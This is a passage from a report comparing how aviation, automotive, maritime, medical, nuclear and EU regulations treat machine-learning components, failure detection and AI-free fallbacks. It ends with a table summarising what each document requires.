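For the most critical functions, EASA's position is stricter than the limp-home argument. Under Issue 02, it will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in items at level C or below on aviation's scale from A, the most critical, to E. Unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, is limited to level D. EASA cites the lack of operational experience and of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

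For large airliners, level C normally applies to functions whose failure would have "major" effects. The rules allow up to about one such failure in 100,000 flight hours. This is the rate in the earlier SIL 1 example, where a hundred copies could provide useful evidence within a few months. The limit therefore falls roughly where testing alone stops being practical.

It is less clear whether a backup could get around the limit. Fenn and colleagues described aircraft designs in which a level A monitor allows engineers to develop the function it checks to the lower level C. Issue 02 forbids any reduction in level for items within a learned constituent, the unit that contains the model and its supporting software, but does not clearly settle whether a monitor outside that unit could lower the level of the whole unit. Bezzecchi and colleagues take the cautious view that developers get no reduction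 merely because the learned component is part of a larger system. Limp-home designs could bring learning into level A functions only if EASA accepted the outside monitor, however good the backup was.

Industry's draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has a similar limit. It would give developers a detailed process for learning assurance. SAE International and EUROCAE, the standards bodies developing it, explain in their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) that the first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service, and only up to level C. For ground systems such as air traffic control, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's Issue 02 on the scales that both documents use.

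The slides also address whether a learned component has a failure rate. They describe a deployed model as "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", much as the doubters in Pai's account would. Yet they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some errors. A detector that is wrong on a known share of images can meet its requirements and still make dangerous mistakes, so the frequency of those mistakes matters even if the detector is called "correct".

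The committee writing ED-324 was aiming for June 2026, but its EUROCAE web page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first American ballot.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules and published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The agency says in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system can be and would not allow safety-related AI to keep learning in operation. A later proposal will connect this framework to the existing aviation rules. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a tighter restriction and told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers.

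The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, open for comment until August 2026 (EASA, 2026), is the first to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and AI that acts with little or no human involvement. Such AI could make automatic fallbacks more important, since there may be no pilot to take over.

### The American approach to aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has begun with individual projects instead of a general framework. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its first example, a function from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. In this function, a small neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power.

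Collins documented the network's design, training data, operating conditions and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules. They deliberately chose a level D function, where a poor recommendation should have little effect on safety because the pilot decides whether to follow it. The case shows that a regulator can accept a learned component on evidence about the component and its limited role, but it offers little evidence about functions in which a wrong answer could kill someone.

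The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Like EASA, it plans to start with the fixed kind. Engineers can then at least be sure the network in service is the one they tested.

### Cars, ships and medical devices

Some rules require a fallback whether or not the system contains AI. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The system must check itself for failures, for instance by confirming that, since the car started, its sensors have detected an object at their full declared range. When the system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a stop. The manoeuvre can begin no sooner than ten seconds after the signal, except after a severe failure,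 when it can begin at once.

This meets much of the fallback condition in the limp-home argument, and it is binding in countries that apply the regulation. But the car may use learned perception during the manoeuvre, and the self-checks are better suited to detecting a dirty or broken sensor than to detecting that a network has overlooked a pedestrian. The new UN rules for fully autonomous driving have to deal with the harder case in which no driver is available. The dispute over "minimal risk" showed that a car required to stop may not stop somewhere safe.

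ISO's PAS 8800 is a voluntary specification for AI in cars. It links AI development to ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and to safety work on the whole vehicle.

The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships includes a "fallback state", which a ship enters when it can no longer stay within the conditions it was designed for. Stopping is not always a suitable fallback, because a ship far from port may have to keep its engines and steering working. The organisation planned to begin with a voluntary code and make a later version mandatory from 2032.

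The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2023 on devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. The guidance recommends a fallback mode for when automatic control cannot continue safely. For example, a drug pump might hold a fixed rate and alert a nurse. The guidance is not binding, and it applies to conventional controllers as well as learned ones. The right fallback depends on the treatment, since a fixed dose that is safe for one patient may harm another.

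### Power stations and industrial plants

The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in 2024. It offers principles, not requirements, under which developers should take more care when a failure would have worse consequences or the AI has more autonomy. An AI that helps staff search maintenance records therefore needs much less protection than one that controls equipment. The principles allow for the separate shutdown systems that nuclear engineers already use, but do not call for an AI-free backup in every case.

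In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control systems more generally. They recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, so that an AI can fail without disrupting critical operations, and advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. Their guidance supports much the same approach as Winther and Fredriksen's, in which AI improves the plant's operation and other systems protect it.

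### EU law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making detectable failures and an AI-free fallback a general legal requirement, but it relies more on people than on backup systems. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers can achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so these plans are optional.

Article 14, on human oversight, is more demanding. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people supervising a high-risk system must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and to intervene or stop the system in a safe state. This resembles detection followed by a human fallback, although the Act sets no general time limit for people to react.

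These articles do not apply directly to aircraft. According to EASA's page on the proposal, the agency wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and will apply them to aviation through its own rules. Road vehicles also have separate legislation.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for most stand-alone systems and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

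The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires that faults and errors in a machine's control system not lead to hazardous situations. If the machine's behaviour can evolve through learning, it must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A manufacturer could meet much of this with physical barriers or fixed limits on the machine's movements.

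### The rules compared

The table shows what the main documents require or recommend for the systems they cover.

| Document | Must failures be detectable? | Must there be a fallback? | Must the fallback be free of AI? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Depends on the design and the required level | Depends on the design and the required level | Advises against AI for fault correction above SIL 1 | Only if a law, regulator or contract requires it |
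| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Needed for designs that switch to a backup | One of three options | Yes, in the option with a backup | No |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Yes, as an objective without a set coverage | One option if other assurance is incomplete | Yes, if developers choose the "traditional" backup | No, but EASA can use it in approving individual projects |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in countries that apply it |
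| FDA guidance on closed-loop devices | Recommended | Recommended | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | People must be able to notice anomalies, where appropriate | People must be able to intervene or stop the system, where appropriate; backup plans are optional | No | Yes, for high-risk systems once the requirements apply |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No general requirement, but faults must not create hazards | People must be able to correct machines that learn | No | Yes, from January 2027 |
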